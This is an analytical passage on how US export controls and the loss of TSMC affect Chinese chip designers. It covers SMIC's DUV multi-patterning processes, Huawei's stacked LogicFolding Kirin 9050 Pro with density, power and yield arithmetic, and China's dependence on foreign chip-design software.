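### Designers on the Entity List

Phytium designs processors for Chinese servers and desktop computers. The United States put it on the Entity List in April 2021 because of its work on supercomputers, and TSMC stopped taking its orders. Phytium had relied on Alchip, a Taiwanese company, to prepare its designs for manufacture. Alchip, which had earned 39% of its 2020 revenue from Phytium, also stopped supplying it. Phytium lost its foundry and its help with physical design together, so its case doesn't show how much each loss mattered.

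In August 2022, the Shanghai start-up Biren presented the BR100, an AI chip with 77 billion transistors, made with TSMC's 7 nm process. Patel and colleagues wrote that many of Biren's designers came from Nvidia's Shanghai office and that the chip's architecture was good, though it resembled Nvidia's. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips, and TSMC suspended Biren's production while it worked out whether the rules applied. A year later, the United States added Biren and Moore Threads, a designer of graphics processors, to its Entity List. It had added Cambricon, an older AI-chip company, in December 2022.

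The companies' own filings give these revenues, in millions of yuan:

| Company | Listed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | December 2022 | 729 | 709 | 1,174 |
| Moore Threads | October 2023 | 46 | 124 | 438 |
| Biren | October 2023 | 0.5 | 62 | 337 |

None of these designers suffered anything like the collapse of Huawei's phone business. Cambricon's revenue fell by 3% in the year after it was added to the US Entity List, then rose by 66% the following year. Moore Threads and Biren each increased their revenue several times over in the year after they were added, though from a very small base.

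However, revenue is a bad measure of how much losing TSMC hurt these designers. US rules were also keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, so customers who would have chosen Nvidia had to consider Chinese alternatives. Huawei's phones had no such protection, since buyers could switch to Apple or Xiaomi. Sales can also hold up after supply is cut, until stocks run out. A fairer measure would compare these designers' sales with what they could have sold if TSMC had kept making their chips, which nobody can observe.

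They are also unrepresentative. The US government listed companies it thought mattered to China's military or AI industry, and that importance also helped them raise money and win Chinese customers. A smaller designer with weaker backing would probably have done worse.

李 reports that in recent years several Chinese companies had moved orders for AI chips and graphics processors to domestic foundries before being cut off from foreign ones, or had at least begun using both. An executive at one of the companies said repeated US rule changes had ended any hope of staying below the limits.

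### Ascend chips from two foundries

Outside the phone business, the best case for comparing foundries is Huawei's Ascend chips, which train and run AI models. HiSilicon designed the Ascend 910, which went on sale in 2019, and TSMC made it on its 7 nm N7+ process. After the cut-off, HiSilicon moved to SMIC's N+2 process for the 910B. *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, written in early 2024, says SMIC's most advanced factory was making Huawei's best phone and data-centre chips from designs adapted from those used at TSMC.

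In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B and found a die, the piece of silicon inside the package, that TSMC had made. TSMC had not knowingly supplied Huawei since September 2020. It traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the mining-chip company Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. That November, TSMC told Chinese designers of AI chips that it would stop making their products at 7 nm and below. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC-made dies in the newer 910C, which combines two dies in one package.

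CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. In June 2025, a senior US export-control official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If each was a 910C with two dies, Huawei needed 400,000 dies, and

2,000,000 / 400,000 = 5,

so the TSMC-made dies would have covered about five years of production at that rate. The official was defending the government's own controls and may have guessed low. Even if the true output was three times as high, the dies would have lasted well over a year.

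SMIC could already make a die for the 910B, so Huawei had a working design and a factory that could produce it. It lacked enough good dies, or good dies at an acceptable cost. TSMC's ability to make a usable die for the same product supports this reading. Huawei may also have wanted TSMC's dies because they performed better, but that would be a manufacturing problem too.

The shortage is surprising given the optimistic forecasts of 2023. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. They calculated that, at 50% yield, this would be enough for more than 10 million dies a year the size of Nvidia's H100, a very large AI chip. They expected that within two years SMIC would be making significant volumes of chips for Huawei, Biren and others that matched Nvidia's older A100.

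One reason for the difference is that defects do much more harm to large dies. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Patel and colleagues had heard that *D* was about 0.14 per square centimetre at SMIC, and about half that at TSMC.

| Die | Area | Yield at SMIC | Yield at TSMC | Shortfall at SMIC |
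|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Kirin 9020) | 1.37 cm² | 83% | 91% | 9% |
| Large AI chip | 8 cm² | 33% | 57% | 43% |

With the same two defect rates, SMIC would get 9% fewer good phone processors from a wafer than TSMC, but 43% fewer large AI dies. The defect rates are hearsay from 2023, and designers can save some faulty AI dies by switching off damaged blocks. Still, the calculation explains how SMIC could supply Huawei's phones while Huawei looked elsewhere for AI dies. Phone processors also compete with AI chips for the same production lines.

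Besides a good die, an AI chip needs fast stacked memory, which Huawei bought abroad, and software that makes it easy to program. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Patel and colleagues noted that MetaX, another Chinese designer, had copied CUDA's interface so that existing programs would run. While arguing for stricter controls on manufacturing equipment, McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best. Even if that figure is right, the gap combines the effects of process, memory and architecture, so it doesn't measure SMIC's weakness alone.

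### The carmakers' turn

In November 2026, many of the designers that had kept their access came close to losing it. A US rule made public on 16 November, which took effect three days later, gives foundries fewer ways to clear advanced chips from Chinese designers for delivery (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC would halt some work at 16 nm and below unless customers had US licences, leaving Chinese designers mostly with 28 and 40 nm. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists phone, television and car chips among the products at risk.

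李 reports that TSMC and Samsung paused several Chinese car-chip projects, including some that had already reached tapeout, packaging or testing. Carmakers usually hold enough chips for four to six months. They can wait for US approval, switch to another company's approved chip, or have a chip redesigned for a Chinese foundry. The table applies the earlier formula for the length of a shortage, *G* = *T* − *N* − *S*, to each option. People in the industry estimated the 2026 figures.

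| Case | Notice (*N*) | Stock (*S*) | Time to new supply (*T*) | Shortage (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's flagship phones, 2020 | 4 months | 6–7 months | 39 months | 28–29 months |
| Car chips: switch to another chip | 3 days | 4–6 months | 7–8 months | 1–4 months |
| Car chips: wait for US approval | 3 days | 4–6 months | 8–12 months | 2–8 months |
| Car chips: move to Chinese 7 nm | 3 days | 4–6 months | over 12 months | over 6 months |

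The approval time dates from when only a handful of companies applied each year. More than 100 companies with over 300 chips are now waiting, and some fear approval will take two years. Others have already finished the process, including NIO, whose chief executive said in early December that the Shenji chip had its US classification and could go into production normally. Several people in the industry expect most car chips to pass, because the United States mainly wants to limit the training of AI models. They are watching whether Xiaomi's 3 nm chip is approved.

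Moving to a Chinese foundry would take the longest, and longer than the table indicates. Chip companies reportedly have to buy 12 nm wafers and increase their orders every quarter, usually for more than a year, before they can apply for 7 nm capacity. They must also redesign the chip for the new process. Chinese foundries would have little reason to make customers wait this way if they had 7 nm capacity to spare.

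If a foundry pauses production of a Chinese-designed chip for a few months, the quickest solution for a carmaker that uses it is to switch to a chip from Nvidia or Qualcomm, and the carmaker's customers might hardly notice. But the Chinese designer could lose the carmaker's business for good, even if its engineers are as good as before.

In an interview that 李 quotes, SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng described another disadvantage of leaving TSMC. Suppliers of licensed blocks, design software and design services have built their products around TSMC's processes for decades. A start-up could use these proven parts to finish an advanced chip without solving every engineering problem itself. Some of the design capability that Chinese companies showed at TSMC therefore came from these suppliers, and companies that moved to SMIC would have to replace that help as well as the factory.

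## Chinese-made chips under the microscope: making and stacking chips without EUV

Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC have to turn mainly to SMIC for advanced chips, so their products depend on what SMIC can make without EUV machines. SMIC says little about its best processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy a phone, slice up its processor and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The images show how closely SMIC packs its transistors and wires, and engineers can work out from the spacing how SMIC must have printed them.

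### How fine a pattern light can print

A lithography machine shines light through a mask and a lens onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Light spreads out as it passes the fine features of the mask, so lines that are too close together blur into one another. The finest set of parallel lines that one exposure can print has

half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA.

The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the photoresist and the angle of the light. Engineers have lowered *k*₁ by improving these, but it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

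The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. With *k*₁ near 0.28, the formula gives

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm,

so one exposure prints lines about 80 nm apart. Even at the theoretical limit of 0.25, the pitch would be 71 nm. For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, the same *k*₁ would give a pitch of 23 nm. Fabs do not get *k*₁ that low with EUV in practice, but one EUV exposure can still replace a long series of DUV steps.

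A fab uses multi-patterning to print finer lines with DUV. In the most common version, it prints ridges 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film off every flat surface, leaving it only on the sides of each ridge. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls for each one, so the walls are 40 nm apart. The fab uses these walls as a stencil for etching the layer below. This is called double patterning. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the sequence with the walls as the new ridges and gets lines 20 nm apart. Both methods produce long parallel lines, so the fab also needs extra masks to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a gap.

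### SMIC's N+3 in cross-section

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 Pro in this way with MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6, its 6 nm process. The table lists the pitch of the finest features. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The metal layers, numbered from the bottom up, carry the wiring.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Patterning SMIC needs |
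|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple |
| Metal 0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | Quadruple |
| Metal 1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| Metal 2 | 40 nm | 40 nm | Double |
| Metal 3 | 44 nm | about 40 nm | Double |
| Metals 4–6 | 80–82 nm | – | Single |

The measurements fit the formula closely. The lines in metals 4 to 6 are spaced almost exactly at the limit of a single exposure, and those in metal 2 are spaced at half that distance. To make metal 1 by double patterning, SMIC has to print ridges 76 nm apart, which takes a *k*₁ of 0.27. Double patterning cannot produce metal 0, because the ridges would have to be 65 nm apart and *k*₁ would be 0.23, below the theoretical minimum. So SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for metal 0, while TSMC can make every metal layer of N6 with double patterning or less.

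The 32.5 nm metal 0 pitch is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's newest laptop processors, made on its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their headline but then called it cherry-picked. Metal 0 carries only short wires inside each standard cell. Intel can use a looser pitch there because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals.

Density is a better measure. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the sizes of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit. They get 113.4 million transistors per mm² for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. Both processes have the same 57 nm spacing between transistor gates, so SMIC's 5% lead comes entirely from its shorter cells, which are 228 nm tall instead of 240 nm. SMIC saves some of that height by putting the electrical contact directly on top of the transistor's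 active area, where it takes no extra room, which TSMC did not do on N6.

SMIC has matched the density of an old TSMC process that uses EUV, without using EUV itself. That is a considerable achievement, but SMIC is still well behind. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes SMIC's N+3 process as significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC's 5 nm chips had been in phones for five years when N+3 arrived.

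Chips of equal density can also differ in speed. TSMC offers N6 customers a compact cell library with two fins per transistor and a faster one with three, and designers use the faster cells where timing is tight. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in all three of the Kirin's CPU core types. They suspect this is because SMIC has few customers and a limited supply of design tools. HiSilicon may therefore have had no faster cells to use in its main core, whose low clock speed accounts for much of its performance deficit.

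### What the extra steps cost

Each round of patterning adds film deposition, etching and usually masks, so the wafer spends longer in the fab. Every added mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer to within a few nanometres. If it is slightly off, a cut lands in the wrong place or a connection misses its wire. These errors add up, so yield tends to fall as steps are added. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning, but gives no figures.

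The cross-sections show some of the difficulty of making chips without EUV. In metal 0, the signal wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width because neighbouring wires come from different stages of the patterning sequence. The trenches that hold the copper also narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. Cross-sections of a few working chips are good evidence of what SMIC can make, but they reveal little about cost because they cannot show how many other chips failed.

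Ahmad and Wagner also estimate what SMIC could do next. Neither of these later processes exists yet, and N+4 and N+5 are their names for them:

| Process | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density (million per mm²) | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 | – |
| N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 | TSMC 6 nm |
| N+4 (estimate) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 | TSMC 5 nm |
| N+5 (estimate) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

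The N+2 density in the table comes from scaling their N+3 figure by cell size, which also reproduces their other estimates exactly.

One more generation, N+4, would thus bring SMIC level with the density of the TSMC process that made the Kirin 9000 in 2020. But its shorter cells would require the metal 2 pitch to shrink to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then need ridges 70 nm apart and a *k*₁ of 0.245, just under the minimum, so metal 2 would also need quadruple patterning. Metal 1 would probably need it too unless SMIC accepted less flexible wiring. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than N+3 did.

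For N+5, SMIC would have to thin the wafer and connect to the transistors from the back. That would relieve crowding on the front, but it requires new process steps that Intel only recently brought into production. Even if SMIC reached a competitive density this way, its chips could still be too expensive to compete if there were no sanctions.

### Foreign machines and Chinese substitutes

The lithography machines for this work come from abroad, almost all from ASML and Japan's Nikon. Analysts at the market research firm TrendForce, quoted by Electronics360, consider lithography the biggest obstacle to Chinese self-sufficiency in high-end chips. They say Chinese companies bought large numbers of foreign machines in advance while domestic toolmakers spent heavily on research. The toolmakers have advanced most in etching, deposition and cleaning, and have also made progress in polishing. Chinese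 authorities now grant construction permits only to new fabs that will use a minimum share of domestic equipment.

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in deposition and etching, which helps SMIC because multi-patterning replaces finer printing with more of those steps. But SMIC still needs a DUV scanner to print the first pattern, and TrendForce expects steady improvement over five years, with no sudden leap to the leading edge.

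Materials are harder to judge because less evidence is public. Japanese companies supply most of the world's advanced photoresist. Peking University researchers reported in November 2025 that they had imaged photoresist molecules in liquid for the first time, which may help someone develop a better photoresist later. The teardown of the Kirin 9030 Pro found current Samsung memory chips in some phones and memory chips from CXMT, a Chinese company, in others. CXMT's process looked about one or two generations older.

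Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong on the government's instructions. If Hua Hong succeeds, Chinese designers will have a second source of advanced chips, and controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less. But TSMC's experience with its American fabs suggests that licensing a process does not automatically transfer its yield.

### Huawei's answer: folding the circuit

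Huawei has been trying to get more out of the processes SMIC already has. On 7 September 2026 it launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes the chip as two layers of circuitry stacked vertically and connected internally. Huawei calls the method LogicFolding.

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, a paper by the head of Huawei's chip business, Tingbo He (2026), explains the reasoning behind it. A processor's clock can tick no faster than its slowest signal can travel from one flip-flop to the next. That travel time is the time the transistors along the way take to switch plus the time it takes to charge the wires between them. SMIC's process limits how fast the transistors switch, but designers can reduce the charging time by making the wires shorter.

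A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay of a bare wire grows with the square of its length. Designers normally break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which slow this growth but use power and space. Folding a circuit onto two layers can place parts that were far apart one above the other, so the signal has only a few micrometres to cross. According to the paper, folding shortened the wiring in one representative core by about 30% and removed more than half of the buffers that distribute the clock signal.

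Huawei connects the layers with hybrid bonding, in which a machine presses two very flat wafers together so that copper pads on their surfaces fuse without solder. The pads on the Kirin 9050 Pro are 1.5 micrometres (µm) apart. According to He, folding works well only if this distance is less than about three times the pitch of the topmost wires. It is 2.1 times that pitch, which is 720 nm.

Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of the same size, 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The size allows a check on Huawei's claim of more than 50 million bonds. With one bond every 1.5 µm in each direction, a die this large has room for

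120.65 mm² / (1.5 µm)² ≈ 54 million,

so the claim is credible if the bonds cover the whole surface. Most of them carry power or nothing. Huawei counts a little over 5 million that carry signals.

The upper die was reportedly made on the N+3 process and the lower one on N+2. Outside analysts inferred this from the photographs, and neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it.

### How much logic is really stacked?

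Other companies already stack chips. AMD's V-Cache, for example, puts extra cache memory on a separate die above or below the processor. Huawei describes something more ambitious, splitting the logic itself between layers. If the second die were mostly memory, LogicFolding would be a finer version of something the industry already sells.

The teardowns agree on the basic layout but differ on what each die contains. IT之家 says one die is for logic and the other is entirely for memory. The reviewer Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports a less clean separation. The lower die holds cache, input and output circuits, and clock generators, but every major block of the processor, including the graphics processor, modem and NPU, spans both dies. In the main CPU core, most of the units that carry out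 instructions are on the upper die, and the two innermost caches lie directly beneath the units that read from and write to them.

Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits, and questions how much logic Huawei has stacked. Huawei's own explanations suggest the amount is modest. At an October briefing covered by 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* (2026), Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, gave the path between a CPU core and its caches as the typical example of a path that folding shortens. The paper by He calls the first version "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected critical paths.

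The number of signal connections supports the same conclusion. Five million connections over 120.65 mm² is one for every 24 µm², an area with room for about 2,700 transistors on the upper die at N+3's density. Even if every bond in some region carried a signal, there would be only one signal connection for roughly every 250 transistors. Huawei could therefore split a core into fairly small pieces where timing is critical, but neighbouring gates cannot routinely sit on different layers across the whole chip.

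Huawei has gone further than V-Cache, which leaves the core's innermost caches in place. There is little public evidence so far of large amounts of logic stacked on other logic.

### Density per footprint and density per layer

Huawei reports that transistor density rose from 155 million per mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the 9050 Pro. It has put the gain at 55% and, in November, at a more precise 53.5%, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026) reports that the new density is close to that of TSMC's first 3 nm process.

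There are two problems with that comparison. The simpler one is the formula. Huawei takes two transistors for every gate position in a cell:

density = 2 / (gate spacing × cell height).

For N+3, that is 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million per mm², which matches Huawei's starting figure. Ahmad and Wagner get 113.4 million for the same process because they measure real circuits, which need gaps between cells. Both methods are legitimate, but their results are not directly comparable. On Ahmad and Wagner's scale, Huawei's 238 million becomes about 175 million.

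The more important problem is that Huawei counts the transistors on both layers but divides by the footprint, the area the stack covers. Stacking therefore raises the density figure even if the transistors are no smaller. Per layer, the average is 238 / 2 = 119 million, 23% less than the 9030 Pro's 155 million. The lower die's older process and the space it loses to vertical power connections probably explain part of that drop. Geekerwan's teardown found about 80,000 of these connections, taking up around 8% of the lower die.

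| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 121 mm² | −14% |
| Total silicon | about 140 mm² | 241 mm² | +72% |
| Density per footprint (Huawei's formula) | 155 million/mm² | 238 million/mm² | +54% |
| Average density per layer | 155 million/mm² | 119 million/mm² | −23% |

Density per footprint matters in a phone, where space is short, and it increases speed by keeping wires short. But the cost of a chip depends mainly on how much silicon the fab has to process, and the stack is worse by that measure.

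The same distinction applies to Huawei's forecast that it will match a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031. Huawei is targeting 400 million transistors per mm², or 295 million on Ahmad and Wagner's scale, and may need a third layer to reach that. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with a TSMC 2 nm layer stacked on a TSMC 3 nm layer, reaches 460 million in 2026, counting both layers. Any chipmaker can stack layers, and those with denser layers gain more from it.

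### Huawei's power figures

Higher density per footprint raises concerns about heat because two layers of working transistors share one surface. In response, Huawei reported measurements from the finished chip showing that, at equal performance, power fell by 66% in the NPU, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the main CPU core, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

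The details make it possible to see where much of the saving came from. Huawei cut the NPU's voltage from 0.85 V to 0.55 V and its frequency by 63% while keeping the same throughput. Since switching power depends on the square of voltage, the lower voltage alone would reduce the energy for a fixed amount of work to

(0.55 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.42

of its earlier level, a saving of 58%. To get from there to 66%, the capacitance that the chip switches per operation has to fall by only about 19%, which is roughly what shorter wires might achieve.

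The NPU could run at such a low voltage because it did about 2.7 times as much work in each clock cycle, which takes far more hardware. Huawei reports that power per unit of area fell by 73%, compared with 66% for power itself, so the NPU's footprint must have grown by about a quarter (0.34 / 0.27 ≈ 1.26). If the NPU fills both layers, it now uses about two and a half times as much silicon. Most of the saving therefore came from running many more transistors slowly. Stacking made room for them, but a designer with a denser process could fit them on one layer.

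The CPU core followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V, which would save 33% of the power at the same clock speed, and that its footprint shrank to 62.5% of the old one. Dividing the core's remaining power, 59% of the old level, by its remaining footprint gives 0.944, which is consistent with the 5.6% fall in power density that Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. Over two layers, though, 62.5% of the footprint could mean up to 25% more silicon than before.

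Huawei's figures for the graphics processor's power savings cannot all describe the same test. It reported a saving of 58% in September and 45% in October. In November it reported a 45% gain in *efficiency*, which would mean only 31% less power for the same work. By Huawei's count, the graphics processor has twice as many computing units as before, so it too could run more hardware at a lower voltage.

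### What independent tests found

Geekerwan tested the chip within a week of its launch, and the results support Huawei's efficiency claims. The CPU used over 30% less power than the 9030 Pro's at the same frequency. With all cores working, its efficiency was almost identical to that of MediaTek's Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. In games, it held the full frame rate about as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and used much less power, according to 快科技. A chip made on a 7 nm-class process would not normally come anywhere near these results.

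Speed improved less. These are 快科技's Geekbench 7 scores:

| Chip | Year | Process | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | SMIC N+3 | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | SMIC N+3 and N+2 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | TSMC 4 nm | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | TSMC 3 nm | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | TSMC 3 nm | 2,520 | 8,571 |

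The single-core score rose by 14% and the all-core score by 20%. Huawei raised the main core's top clock speed by 12.7%, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, which would account for nearly all of the single-core gain. The new speed only roughly matches the 3.13 GHz of the Kirin 9000's main core in 2020.

The test understates the chip somewhat, because Geekbench 7 was not yet well suited to Huawei's operating system and a thin folding phone has little room for cooling. 快科技 estimates that true performance is 10 to 15% higher. The same software problem may have lowered the older Kirin's score, in which case the measured improvement between the two chips is about right.

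Folding also accounts for only part of the improvement. Huawei itself credits a new generation of architecture and other changes as well. One of these changes, adjusting the clock signals after manufacture, alone contributed over 5% of the chip's performance, according to He's paper. Nobody outside Huawei has tested flat and folded versions of the same design, which would show how much folding contributes.

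### Heat, yield and cost

The power measurements ease the worry about heat only for a chip that does the same work as its predecessor. If designers use the time they save to raise clock speeds, power goes up again, as He acknowledges. Huawei plans to do some of this, and its roadmap puts the main core at 3.39 GHz in 2027 and 4 GHz in 2029. The 2027 chip already exists, and Xu said in October that its tests had so far met expectations. Huawei's equal-performance figures do not show how warm a Kirin 9050 Pro gets after half an hour of heavy use, which also depends on the phone.

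Yield may be the larger difficulty. According to TechSoda, Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them, partly because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict the machines that bond individual dies. The two dies are the same size, which fits this account. But bonding whole wafers prevents Huawei from selecting the good dies first, so a faulty die on the upper wafer also wastes the good one beneath it.

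The simple yield formula used earlier for AI chips, *Y* = e^(−*AD*), shows the effect. Suppose that both processes have 0.14 defects per cm², the figure Patel and colleagues heard for SMIC in 2023, and that bonding itself never fails:

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon in each chip | 140 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Chips that work | 82% | 71% |
| Silicon processed per working chip | 170 mm² | 338 mm² |

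SMIC would have to process about twice as much silicon for each working chip. The true figure depends on defect rates that SMIC does not publish. It could be better, because much of the lower die is memory, which usually has spare rows that can replace faulty ones. It could also be worse, because N+3 is newer and harder to make than N+2 and bonding sometimes fails. He's paper lists a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy" among its bonding specifications, so that yield probably refers to the connections between the dies, not to finished chips.

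Huawei uses the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones. The standard Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035. An analyst cited by IT之家 took this as a sign that the yield of finished stacks is still low. That fits the arithmetic, but the evidence is weak because phone makers often reserve their best chip for their top models.

No two wafers are exactly alike, which also complicates stacking. Transistors on one may switch faster than those on the other, especially when the wafers come from different processes, so signals that cross between them can arrive too early or too late. Designers must allow extra timing margin or add circuits to correct the mismatch. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* lists rising cost, heat and design software as the main challenges for the approach.

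The bonding machines are less of a bottleneck than lithography. Austria's EV Group makes wafer-to-wafer bonders that China can still buy, and TechSoda names Naura and Piotech as Chinese suppliers whose tools can achieve the 1.5 µm spacing. Huawei therefore relies somewhat less on lithography, where China is weak, and more on bonding, where it has more options. That makes LogicFolding partly a manufacturing advance, even though Huawei presents it as a new way to design chips.

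LogicFolding also uses more good dies, which SMIC is short of. Using twice the silicon for each processor could be worthwhile if Huawei's main problem were the speed or battery life of its phones. It looks much worse for AI chips, where the number of good dies has been the problem. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until around 2030.

### The gap with Apple, and Qualcomm's licence

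According to 快科技, the research firm Bernstein called the Kirin 9050 Pro an underrated breakthrough and estimated that Huawei's phone chips now trail Apple's by about three years, down from four. Bernstein noted that the chip beat the A17 Pro, Apple's 2023 processor, in Geekbench 6 with all cores running.

Three years is a fair estimate of Huawei's lag on that test, but too low for a single core. In the Geekbench 7 scores, the A17 Pro is 50% faster than the 9050 Pro on one core, and still about 30% faster if Huawei's score is raised by 15% to allow for the software problem. Apple's M1 core, from 2020, was 57% faster than the 9030 Pro's main core. A 14% improvement in Huawei's core would still leave the M1 about 38% ahead, although the two comparisons use different tests. On one core, Huawei is still some way behind what Apple was selling six years ago. It has caught up much more in work that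 can be shared among many cores, where extra silicon can make up for slower cores.

In October 2026, Qualcomm agreed to license the patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Huawei spokesperson cited in Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026). The article treated the agreement as support for Huawei's chipmaking. The joint announcement published by Huawei (2026) describes a broad exchange of licences across many fields. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* reports that Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents in computing, AI and networking, and that the deal needs regulatory approval.

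Large technology companies often sign such agreements to avoid suing each other, so the licence does not show that Qualcomm intends to fold its own chips, but it suggests that Huawei's design work has some value to a leading competitor. If Qualcomm did fold its chips, it could have TSMC make both layers, and Huawei would face a rival with the same technique and better transistors.

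## What design itself depends on: software and licensed blocks

Designing a folded chip like the Kirin 9050 Pro requires software that can spread one circuit over two layers. Most chip-design software comes from American suppliers, and most phone processors use cores or instruction sets from Britain's Arm. The definition of design capability used so far assumes access to both. If Chinese designers lost that access and could not find substitutes, chips like the Kirin 9000 would be weaker evidence of Chinese strength, and design would be a second weak point in China's chip industry.

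### Who supplies the software

The market for EDA software and licensed blocks was worth about $18 billion in 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, who give Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens over 85% of it. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) puts their combined share at 74% in 2024. Part of the difference is that the higher figure includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. At single steps of the design process, Kundojjala and colleagues find that one or two products have almost the whole market:

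| Step | Leading software | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the chip's behaviour | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium | 45–50%, 40–45% |
| Converting code into logic gates | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Checking that signals arrive on time | Synopsys PrimeTime | over 90% |
| Checking the layout against the foundry's rules | Siemens Calibre | over 85% |

Most of these programs work on the output of an earlier one. A company that replaces the program that converts code into gates has to redo the layout and all the later checks, so companies rarely switch.

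The same three suppliers lead in China. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) cites ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy, which put the three suppliers' share of the Chinese market at 90% in 2021 and about 80% in 2023. Chinese suppliers had 6% in 2018, 11.5% in 2020 and 12.5% in 2022. Estimates differ by several points, even within that one report. TrendForce estimates that China met just over 10% of its own needs by 2024 and calls this a marked improvement, but compared with the 2020 figure it looks like no progress. Market shares also leave out an important supplier, Huawei, which writes design software for its own use.

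Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, had 6% of the home market in 2024. It says its software supports designs down to 7 nm, but supporting some steps at 7 nm is much easier than covering the whole process. A 2023 industry report cited by Reinsch and Junusova found that Chinese products covered about 70% of EDA categories and did not yet form a complete chain. Univista, founded by former Synopsys and Cadence staff, fills part of the gap. TrendForce reports that it is seen as the only Chinese company to cover all of digital verification and the circuits added to make finished chips testable. Use of Chinese software is spreading from 28 nm towards 14 nm. Huawei says its own programs can design chips at 14 nm and above.

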